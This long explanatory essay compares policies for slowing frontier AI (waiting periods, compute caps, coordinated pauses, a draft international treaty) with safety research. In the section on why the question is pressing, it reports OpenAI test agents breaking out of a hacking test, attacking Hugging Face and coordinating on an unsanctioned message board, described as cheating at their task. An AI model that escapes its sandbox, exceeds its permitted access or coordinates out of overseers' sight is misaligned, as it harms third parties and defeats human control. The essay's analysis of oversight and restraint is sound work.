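# Long-shot policies for restraining frontier AI, and how they compare with safety research

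## What is being compared, and why it matters now

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, do most of that work. Some people who worry about where it leads want to slow or stop it through company promises, laws or treaties, but many of them admit that the strongest measures will probably never happen. Should someone with money or a career to devote to the problem put it into a policy that will probably fail, or into research on making AI systems safer?

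Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Alignment is the match between how an AI system behaves and how its developers meant it to behave, and safety research is the technical work of achieving alignment and detecting when it is missing. A chatbot that flatters its users is misaligned in a small way. Most calls for restraint stem from fear of a much larger problem, loss of control, in which AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer correct or stop them. The worry is greatest for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, since such a system could presumably outplan anyone who tried to switch it off. Superintelligence might also arrive quickly. AI models already help their developers build new models, and as they get better at this, each generation could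 speed up the next, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, published an essay in March 2026 on how restraint and research fit together. It builds on three "security factors" from his earlier essay, *Paths and waystations in AI safety*. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast the risk from a particular kind of development. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

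A company deciding whether to build its next, stronger model needs risk evaluation to judge whether it can handle the model, and safety progress to be able to handle it. If it finds that it isn't ready, it needs restraint to keep from going ahead anyway. Strength in one factor doesn't make up for a complete lack of another. Excellent research that arrives six months late is no help, and neither is a long wait in which nobody learns anything. Restraint and safety research compete for the same money and people, but much of the point of restraint is to give the research time to work.

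Carlsmith argues that safety work takes time, and that if some stage of AI development leaves too little time for it, the result could be catastrophic. Handing the alignment work to AI systems would make it faster, but those systems would need time too. If opponents of restraint accept that some realistic futures require it, he says, their position for those futures amounts to "our plan is to die". He assumes that loss of control is a serious possibility and sets aside readers who think it silly. He thinks the hard questions are about whether anyone can supply the restraint when it is needed, which this argument doesn't settle. He also disagrees with advocates who want the safety community to all but abandon technical work and campaign for restraint instead.

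### Kinds of restraint

Restraint means deliberately slowing, limiting or stopping frontier AI development for the sake of safety. This includes several quite different measures, and people often misunderstand each other's arguments because they have different ones in mind.

Pacing slows development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, but he explicitly does not want to halt model training or technical progress. A halt stops development beyond a set limit, such as a level of capability or an amount of training compute, either for a period or indefinitely. There is no sharp boundary between the two. Carlsmith favours a staged regime in which developers wait at each new level until they meet its safety standard,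 then move on to the next. Whether that is pacing or a series of short halts depends on how long the waits are. He warns against picturing a single big pause after which the race resumes exactly where it left off.

Restraint can also be individual or collective. A company that is ahead of its competitors can slow down and use its lead for safety work, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", or it can drop out of the race and accept falling behind. It can do either without anyone else's consent. But a lead gives it only limited time, and the companies that stay in the race go on creating the risk. Collective restraint means that several actors slow down together under an agreement, a law or a threat. A national law can be both individual and collective, since it binds every company in the country while the country itself may be acting alone. Carlsmith is more hopeful about domestic regulation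 than about anything international, though he describes himself as still fairly pessimistic about it in absolute terms. No government exists to enforce rules between countries, and he doubts that creating one would be wise.

Restraining AI now is also different from building the means to restrain it later, which Carlsmith calls "building the brakes". For example, Amodei's essay commits Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. This doesn't slow anything down, but it would let outsiders check whether Anthropic kept a later promise to slow down. Someone who thinks a halt today would be a mistake can still want brakes, and Carlsmith considers the case for having the option especially strong. But brakes have no effect until someone uses them, so their value depends on a later decision that may never come.

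### What makes a policy a long shot

A long-shot policy would have a very large effect if it succeeded, but it will probably fail, either because nobody adopts it or because it doesn't work once adopted.

Two quantities matter for a long-shot policy. The first is its chance of success, which is the chance that the relevant people adopt it multiplied by the chance that it works once adopted. For example, using invented numbers, a treaty with a 10% chance of adoption and a 50% chance of working once adopted has a 5% chance of success. The second is how much the policy would lower the probability of loss of control if it succeeded. Years of delay are only a rough stand-in for this effect, because a year that researchers use well is worth more than one they waste. A low chance of success is not enough to make a policy a long shot in this sense, so a petition that is sure to fail and would change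 nothing even if it succeeded does not count.

The standard case of a long shot is a global treaty under which the United States, China and everyone else stop frontier AI development. Rival governments would have to sign it, keep to it through changes of leadership and deal with any country that refused. Carlsmith writes that the most salient objection to restraint on this scale is simply that it is so unlikely. If the treaty held, though, it could delay frontier development by years everywhere at once. A company's decision to wait 14 days after finishing each new model before using it in its own AI research is not a long shot. The company can do this by itself with only a modest sacrifice, so adoption is likely, but the effect is small because its competitors carry on and it delays its own research by only two weeks per model.

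Many proposals fall somewhere in between, and their chances can change. Carlsmith thinks people give too much weight to present politics when they estimate the chance of serious restraint, because political will could change a great deal once AI starts to disrupt more people's lives. The definition can also fit safety research, since a programme that aims to make superintelligence reliably safe may have a small chance of working and an enormous payoff if it does.

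### How the argument got here

That last observation is close to the main argument of Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), an essay that helped to open the debate. Grace complained that people who feared human extinction from AI had mostly dismissed the idea of slowing it down without much thought. They put immense effort into immense technical problems, she wrote, but treated persuading and coordinating people as hopeless. She argued that nobody had shown slowing AI to be harder than the technical work, and that both deserved the same ambition, though she did not claim to have shown that slowing AI was easier. She was tentative about whether anyone should actually try it, and her first guess was "probably".

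People still raise the objections Grace collected. They argue that less careful companies or hostile countries would pull ahead, that campaigning would alienate the safety community's friends inside AI companies, and that delay is futile because everyone would die a few years later anyway. Grace suspected that arguments like the last one came from a bad habit of treating a temporary delay as no delay at all. She also pointed out that societies hold back valuable technologies quite often. One of her examples is good evidence that restraint is possible but awkward for her side, because it is equally good evidence that restraint can lead to deaths. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection was killing some 500,000 people a year worldwide.

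In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's newest model.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could have done little with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception or hacking, so studying their alignment problems would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. The models of 2026 do show the behaviour that researchers need to study. He argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it on alignment.

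This argument is persuasive about laboratory research but weaker about everything else. Governments could have used 2023 to work out how to monitor compute or verify an agreement, and neither required a more capable model to experiment on. Amodei lists public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down now, but the public could have deliberated then too. He also runs a company that competes at the frontier, which gives him an obvious interest in pacing development rather than halting it. That interest doesn't make him wrong, and it is unusual for someone in his position to call for any slowdown.

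### Why the question is pressing

One of the two reasons Amodei gives for changing his mind is an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when they broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as Booth reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026). InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents (AI models acting on their own) took part. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. Observers called it the first real case of loss of control, though the attack ended and the immediate damage was limited, so it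 falls well short of the outcome defined above. The security researcher Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker, for *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (2026), that the agent had cheated at its task rather than gone rogue. He may be right about the motive, but that offers little assurance that the next test will be contained.

Amodei's other reason is speed, and the best evidence for it comes from inside his own company, Anthropic. Over about 11 weeks, researchers from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data on model performance, training compute and staffing, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it was a year earlier. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating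 AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), by Chan and Huamani, quotes METR's finding that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as it had in the previous two. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation, and tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Progress seems to have sped up, but it is less certain that the pace doubled. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 times the old pace, which is barely any speedup, to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the tasks have clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the latest figure too high. Outsiders cannot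 check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR does not think AI can yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. But Anthropic's researchers described signs that this could come soon, and METR found no obvious bottleneck.

A companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), bears on Carlsmith's second factor, risk evaluation. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk. But it thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already, and judged that the public report understated the acceleration. If a developer with a strong interest in safety can misjudge its own speed, risk evaluation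 is too weak for the other two factors to make up for easily.

The choice between restraint and research depends on how fast capabilities improve relative to safety research. If capabilities improve twice as fast and safety research does not speed up, researchers have half as long before AI reaches any given level. If AI also doubles the speed of safety research, the shorter time does not set them back. METR's estimate of a doubling covers only capabilities.

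Five days after METR published, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, worked out what the estimate would imply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group put the AI-driven part of the speed-up at 1.7 times the historical pace, roughly 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74). Under even the group's most aggressive model from less than three months before, an AI-driven speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance of happening by November. The forecasters all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" some time in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI ones, even if it could have the best human team in the world. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive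 before 2028.

METR's report was the biggest single influence on the new forecast, so the forecast does not independently confirm METR's finding. The group published in a hurry, warned of possible errors, and has no firm explanation of why its previous model was so far off. Its simpler extrapolations range from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Even the later date is soon by the standards of diplomacy. A treaty that takes three years to negotiate would come after the event it was meant to prevent, which lowers its chance of working, while anything that could take effect within a year would be worth more than it seemed in the summer. In line with their forecast, Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause first and an international agreement after it.

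## Restraint by companies or one country, and the time it buys

A company can change its practice in a week, and a national law could in principle take effect within months. Given forecasts that AI may automate AI research in 2027, that speed is the main advantage of acting without an international agreement, but competitors elsewhere carry on.

### Burning a lead and dropping out

Suppose one company is three months ahead of its closest competitor. It can spend up to three months on alignment and security and still reach the next level of capability first. Carlsmith calls this burning a lead. If it spends four months, the competitor gets there a month earlier, possibly with less care. The company can therefore delay that level of AI worldwide by at most three months, and it can use its lead only once.

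In his November follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei roughly estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). So one American company could slow down for a few months at most before losing its lead, and all of them together could slow down for perhaps a year. The estimate of the lead over China may be a little pessimistic. Some Chinese progress comes from training on the outputs of American models or stealing American methods, so an American slowdown would also slow China, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier*.

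A company can stay out of the race for as long as it likes, but this gives the world no more time than if the leader had slowed down until its lead was gone. If the leader quits, the runner-up reaches the same level of AI capability a few months later. If the third-place company quits, that date hardly changes unless its staff and chips also leave the field, and they would more likely go to its competitors.

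A company that drops out also gives up influence over the others. Amodei calls this influence the "Race to the Top". He writes that when recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some safety practice, those companies become much more interested in the practice. But he concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company can still exert this influence from behind, though less strongly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses the concession against him, and considers Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate anyway. I think the concession does weaken Amodei's case, because it supports staying near the frontier rather than trying to lead it.

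Parrack (2026) works out a more generous limit for a country in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that the real American advantage over China is about nine times as much AI compute, which matters more than a few months' lead in research. A leading American laboratory has roughly 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, so Parrack estimates that the American laboratory is about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If that is right, American companies could give up some of their lead, run at about half speed, and still keep up with China for as long as the compute advantage lasted. But the advantage depends on export controls holding. Parrack also warns that the American lead is close to illusory while China could steal model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and catch up overnight.

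Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei appears to think a domestic slowdown could be enough. They disagree mostly about how hard alignment is, and the answer largely determines how useful the measures below are.

### A waiting period for new models

Amodei wants US law to set a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. A company that finished a new frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could later make the wait much longer. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

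The rule needs a clear starting point, because developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a detailed scheme in which the waiting period starts when the developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the checkpoint's exact weights. Until the period ends, the only things the developer may do internally with that checkpoint are test its safety and continue training it. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, since some problems, such as those that arise when many agents work together, take longer to appear. In an emergency, the auditor could end the wait early for one named checkpoint so that the developer can use it to deal with a specific incident.

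annawang considered also blocking the training of the next checkpoint and decided against it. Developers would then have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Better algorithms would also pile up during the delay, ready to produce a jump when training resumed.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) proposes adding the condition that no model may help build its successor until the public has been using it for at least 90 days. Many more people would then have a chance to find its faults, but also to misuse it. A company that held back a model to prevent misuse could not use it for research at all.

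In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) put the rule into the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, which simulates how AI progress speeds up as AI systems take over AI research. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37.

The model centres on the feedback loop of recursive self-improvement. A waiting period delays this loop without breaking it, because researchers keep working with the best AI model that has finished its wait, which is only slightly behind the new one. If research stopped completely during each wait, six models in a row would add a full year of delay. Because research continues, the only loss from each wait is the extra progress the new model could have contributed over the old one.

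That difference depends on how fast AI is improving. As a simplified illustration, suppose AI help makes research speed double every year. Researchers limited to AI that is 60 days old would then work at about 89% of the speed they could have reached. With a doubling every four months, they would work at 71%, and with a doubling every two months, at 50%. (The fraction is 2 to the power of minus the wait divided by the doubling time.) A waiting period therefore slows research a little now and more later, when AI is improving itself quickly.

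Lifland and colleagues estimate the current AI-driven speed-up at 1.7 times, so even a complete ban on AI help would cut the pace only to about 59% of what it is now.

Lifland reports the same pattern of small effects early and larger ones later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. If the wait stayed at 14 days throughout, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks. He calls the proposal helpful but would make the wait longer.

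Longer waits cause more delay, but with diminishing returns. In Gould and Bostock's results, a 14-day wait adds about 2.6 days of delay per day of waiting, and a 60-day wait adds 2.1. This is probably because a long wait slows the whole loop, and an old model is less out of date when progress is slower.

Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not buy the "extra year or two" he hopes for, and four months is well short of that. Lifland's figures are also generous in one respect, because they are based on a wait that starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could try to advance in steps too small to count.

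### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Amodei says the company had raised its standards for alignment and security and wanted time to meet them. He says no incident prompted the decision.

He calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Both views can be right. Anthropic may sell its next model six weeks later, which is a commercial sacrifice. But its researchers keep running experiments in the meantime, so the January run will start with better methods than a November run would have had, which makes up for most of the lost time.

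It would be unfair to judge the decision only by days of delay, though, because its stated purpose was to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights from theft. Six weeks may be enough to do some of that, even if dangerous AI arrives almost on schedule. Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to alignment and safety, as RogerDearnaley pointed out in a comment on StanislavKrym's post. That could slow capability research while it lasts, and the estimate of two to three days leaves this out because it covers only the training run.

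Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause protects the public from misuse, but it does much less to prevent loss of control, since the company can still use unreleased models internally.

### Capping the compute that goes to capability research

Delaying one training run achieves little because the company moves its chips and staff to other research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, therefore propose capping the share of its compute that a company can use to make AI more capable, at 15% in their main estimate. The company could use the rest to serve customers, filter out misuse and study safety.

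They illustrate the idea with an example company, whose compute use is shown below. The example stops at 20%, so it is milder than the 15% cap.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic later used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Filters against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Safety and other non-capability research | 4% | 11% |
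| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The cap applies to the top two rows, so the capability share falls from 66% to 20%. Of the 46 points this frees, 32 go to customers and 14 are split evenly between misuse filters and non-capability research. A company under such a cap has far more AI to sell, which should make the rule easier to bear than an outright pause. To reach 15%, the company would have to move another five points.

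Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would buy about a year. A crude check suggests that this is roughly the right size. In Parrack's figures, research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. Going from 66% to 15% divides capability compute by 4.4, which by that rule would make research about 2.1 times slower, so a year's work would take a little over two years.

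The cap depends on accurate measurement. Larsen and Dean want each company to log every job on its chips, recording who ran it, on what hardware and for how long. The company would then sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. Anything that makes AI more capable would count as capability work, even if it also helps safety. An outside auditor would check the result.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, on the proposal's own website, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest publishing the figures every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company classes as non-capability work. They admit that the basic version would not withstand a company determined to cheat, which could use chips outside the audit or label capability research as something else. They think stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage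 points of total compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, two-fifths more than the cap allows.

Waiting periods need much the same audit. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could break a waiting period on chips that inspectors don't see while obeying it on the rest. The disclosures are also a good example of developing tools for restraint early, since a company can start publishing them before anyone agrees on a cap.

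A cap on AI R&D compute and a waiting period before deployment work well together, because the cap slows research immediately while the wait matters more once AI is doing most of the work. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally use both. They rate a cap alone as similar to or slightly better than a wait alone, but if one turned out to be much more feasible, they would push for that one.

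In August, Lifland and colleagues had proposed stricter options to the US government. One requires companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety work that they publish, which leaves no more than 5% for capability research. Another lets companies do AI research only with models that finished training about nine months earlier. The simplest option, a temporary pause on improving frontier models, could work by requiring companies to use all their compute to run existing models.

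Ideally, they would then move to a limit on risk itself, such as less than 1% existential risk per month, with independent assessors judging each company. This limit is looser than it sounds, since 1% a month compounds to about 11% a year. Assessors would also have to measure existential risk, which nobody yet knows how to do well.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses an economic model to examine whether compute for safety has to come out of capability research. A company could take it from customers instead, which would leave the dates of new capabilities unchanged. If development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, Gan finds that moving compute from customers to safety, with most of the shift made early, cuts this to 51%. That is within one point of the result from the best rule he tested that also cuts capability research.

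If he is right, safety spending could achieve much of what people want from a compute cap without any delay. Larsen and Dean's example, which gives most of the freed compute to customers, would then be wrong to put customers ahead of safety research. But the result holds for a fixed budget of lost customer services. It also depends on an assumption about how quickly extra compute turns into safety knowledge, which is one of the main disagreements in this debate.

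### Pauses after a failed safety test

Waiting periods and compute caps apply whether or not a model looks dangerous, whereas other schemes stop work only when a test finds a dangerous capability. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out one such scheme in five steps. Developers first test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and any similar models. Other developers are then told, and they also pause work on similar models. During the pause, the developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards. Everyone resumes once the work meets agreed safety thresholds.

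They describe four ways to organise this. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or sign an agreement with one another. They could all hire the same auditor, who would tell the others when one company's model failed a test. Or the law could require both the tests and the pauses.

The main legal obstacle is antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to hold back production. A joint pause could look like such an agreement, whatever its motive. Alaga and Schuett suggest that a third party, such as the shared auditor, could reduce the problem by passing on the warnings. A legal requirement should reduce it further, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than agreeing among themselves.

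The paper leaves two harder questions open: how bad a test result must be to trigger a pause, and which models count as "similar". In a survey it cites, 93% of 51 experts thought laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That is strong support for the principle, but most of a company's argument over whether to pause would be about what counts as "sufficiently" dangerous.

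Something like the first half of the scheme has since happened. Parrack reports that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. But no agreement required its competitors to stop too, so they could continue.

The delay from such a scheme is hard to estimate in advance, because it could range from nothing, if no model fails, to years, if one fails in a way that nobody can fix. Lifland prefers compute caps to blocking models until their safety catches up, and he doubts that the present science of risk assessment can settle disputes over which models to block. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* separately argues that pauses don't maximise the time spent at the critical levels of capability, and that layered limits on research compute would do this better. That objection is strongest against a pause on a fixed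 date, since one triggered by a dangerous test result should at least come when there is something worth studying.

### Limits on measured capability

A limit could also apply to capability itself, as in the staged regime Carlsmith favours. A developer whose models reached a set capability level would have to show adequate safeguards before going further.

Such limits need a measure of ability. Lifland and colleagues suggest using a single index of benchmark results, ideally including some private tests that are harder to game, to adjust their compute limits as AI improves. Another candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each word that might come next, and perplexity is low when the model gives high probabilities to the words that actually come next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if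 it were choosing among ten equally likely words. (Formally, perplexity is *e* raised to the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each correct word.) Perplexity is appealing because it is a single number, takes little computation, and doesn't require anyone to decide what counts as a dangerous skill.

But predicting text is only part of what makes a model capable. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company at its perplexity limit could therefore keep building more capable models. Perplexity might still be useful as one measure among several. How much time any capability limit would gain depends on where laboratories or regulators set it and how hard it is to show that safeguards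 are adequate.

### Comparing the estimates

Most of the numbers above are less independent than they look. Gould and Bostock's figures and Lifland's are all based on the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, so their agreement mainly shows that they ran similar calculations. The AI Futures Project also published Larsen and Dean's estimate.

The model's forecasts are also sensitive to its assumptions. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant in which AI gets better more slowly at judging whether a promising research result has real value. This moved the arrival of AI able to do nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029, a shift of 20 months, which is longer than any delay in the table. The estimated delays may be less sensitive to such assumptions than the dates are, because a rule's effect is the difference between two runs of the same model, but precise figures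 such as 126 days deserve little weight. The ranking of the policies is more believable, with a strict compute cap causing a longer delay than a waiting period of two or three months, and the waiting period causing a far longer delay than postponing one training run.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Source | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company burns its lead | A few months at most | Amodei, quoted by StanislavKrym | Competitors do not slow down |
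| The US burns its lead over China | Rarely more than 6–12 months | Amodei, quoted by StanislavKrym | China keeps its pace and steals nothing decisive |
| 14-day wait | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock | AI Futures takeoff model; research continues on the previous model |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock | Same as for the 14-day wait |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months to automated AI research; 3.5–5 months to nearly all white-collar work | Lifland | AI Futures takeoff model; covers every improvement from January 2027 |
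| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | Lifland | AI Futures modelling; other research continues |
| 15% cap on capability compute | About a year | Larsen and Dean | Starts in January 2027; little hidden or mislabelled compute |
| Pause after a failed test | No estimate | Alaga and Schuett | Tests detect the danger and competitors pause too |

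## An international halt and how compliance would be checked

All the measures discussed so far leave at least one competitor free to carry on. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China paused together and nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They conclude that a halt has to cover the whole world and have drafted a treaty for such a halt.

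### The draft treaty

The four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that thinks superintelligence built any time soon would probably cause human extinction. They published the draft in November 2025. They say that they are not experts in international law, that many of their numbers are guesses, and that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist.

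The US and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council. They would be its only members at first, and each would have a veto. A technical body under the council would handle the details, and its director could change the limits immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

The draft's central rule limits how much computation a developer may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. It bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must submit its code and data in advance, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Below 10²², anyone may train a model without permission. Further training of existing models has a separate limit of 10²³. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models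 exceeded the main limit, and many of their developers had released the weights, so no treaty could recall those models.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times what the draft allows. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

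Inspectors need to know where the chips are to check a training limit effectively. Each member would have 120 days to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Members would update their chip registers every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and destroy old ones only under supervision. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and a factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

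The 16-chip threshold follows from the training limits. According to the paper, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A cluster just small enough to escape inspection would therefore have to run continuously for two years to break the main limit.

Owners could keep running existing models, such as the current versions of ChatGPT, inside the declared facilities. To make sure owners weren't training large new models, inspectors would use cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some jobs to confirm that the owner had described them honestly. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

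The draft also restricts research, because better methods would let developers build more capable models without exceeding the computing limits. The restrictions cover improved methods for training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across scattered chips, kinds of AI other than machine learning, and more efficient AI chips. Work on narrow applications such as drug discovery stays legal. To check compliance, the US and China would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

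Members couldn't sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to countries outside the treaty. If one of those countries tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would normally begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, any member could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. The same rules would apply to a member that cheats. As precedents, Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran could not retaliate nearly as hard as the US or China, the two countries most able to break the treaty.

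A member must let inspectors into a suspicious site within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council agrees unanimously, so either the US or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. The two countries would therefore depend heavily on their own spies and satellites, which the draft forbids members to obstruct.

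A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters. The paper acknowledges that this is hard to enforce, citing North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

The treaty has no end date. The paper suggests lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse are in place. A cautious project under global monitoring would then build superintelligence. None of these conditions appears in the treaty articles, which leave all changes to the council. The US or China could therefore prolong the halt indefinitely by refusing to agree to end it. The authors think it might need to last for decades anyway.

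Scher and colleagues believed the draft would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, but warned that progress in AI would weaken it. One of its assumptions already looks out of date. The draft lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, those models didn't clearly seem able to do much to advance AI research. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that the models of late 2026 can. Besides checking whether anyone is training new models, inspectors would now have to check what people use existing ones for, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much harder and perhaps eventually impossible.

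### An off switch, a managed slowdown and the threat of sabotage

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes an "off switch", an international version of Carlsmith's brakes. It consists of the technology, laws and institutions that would let a legitimate authority stop dangerous AI work worldwide. Governments would need to know where the chips are, how to shut down a dangerous project and who may give the order. A halt might begin with an emergency response to an immediate danger, followed by a pause of months or years and, if necessary, a much longer moratorium.

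Barnett and Scher also worked on the treaty and want an eventual halt, but the off switch would require less of governments at first. The treaty paper argues against waiting, because nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous. Waiting also lets more chips spread and means that models will be more capable when the halt begins.

The AI Futures Project proposes a deal that lets development continue under joint control. In its scenario *Plan A*, published in July 2026, the US and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The group says in *AI 2040*, the post that introduced the scenario, that superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The group recommends this course but doesn't expect events to follow it.

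Under the deal described in *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026), the two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres called "whitesites", where each side could send auditors. The monitoring technology would take a year or two to prepare. Companies would continue to train models, but only below a capability ceiling that both countries would raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s the countries would stop raising it, at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans, and use those AI systems, under heavy guard, to work on alignment.

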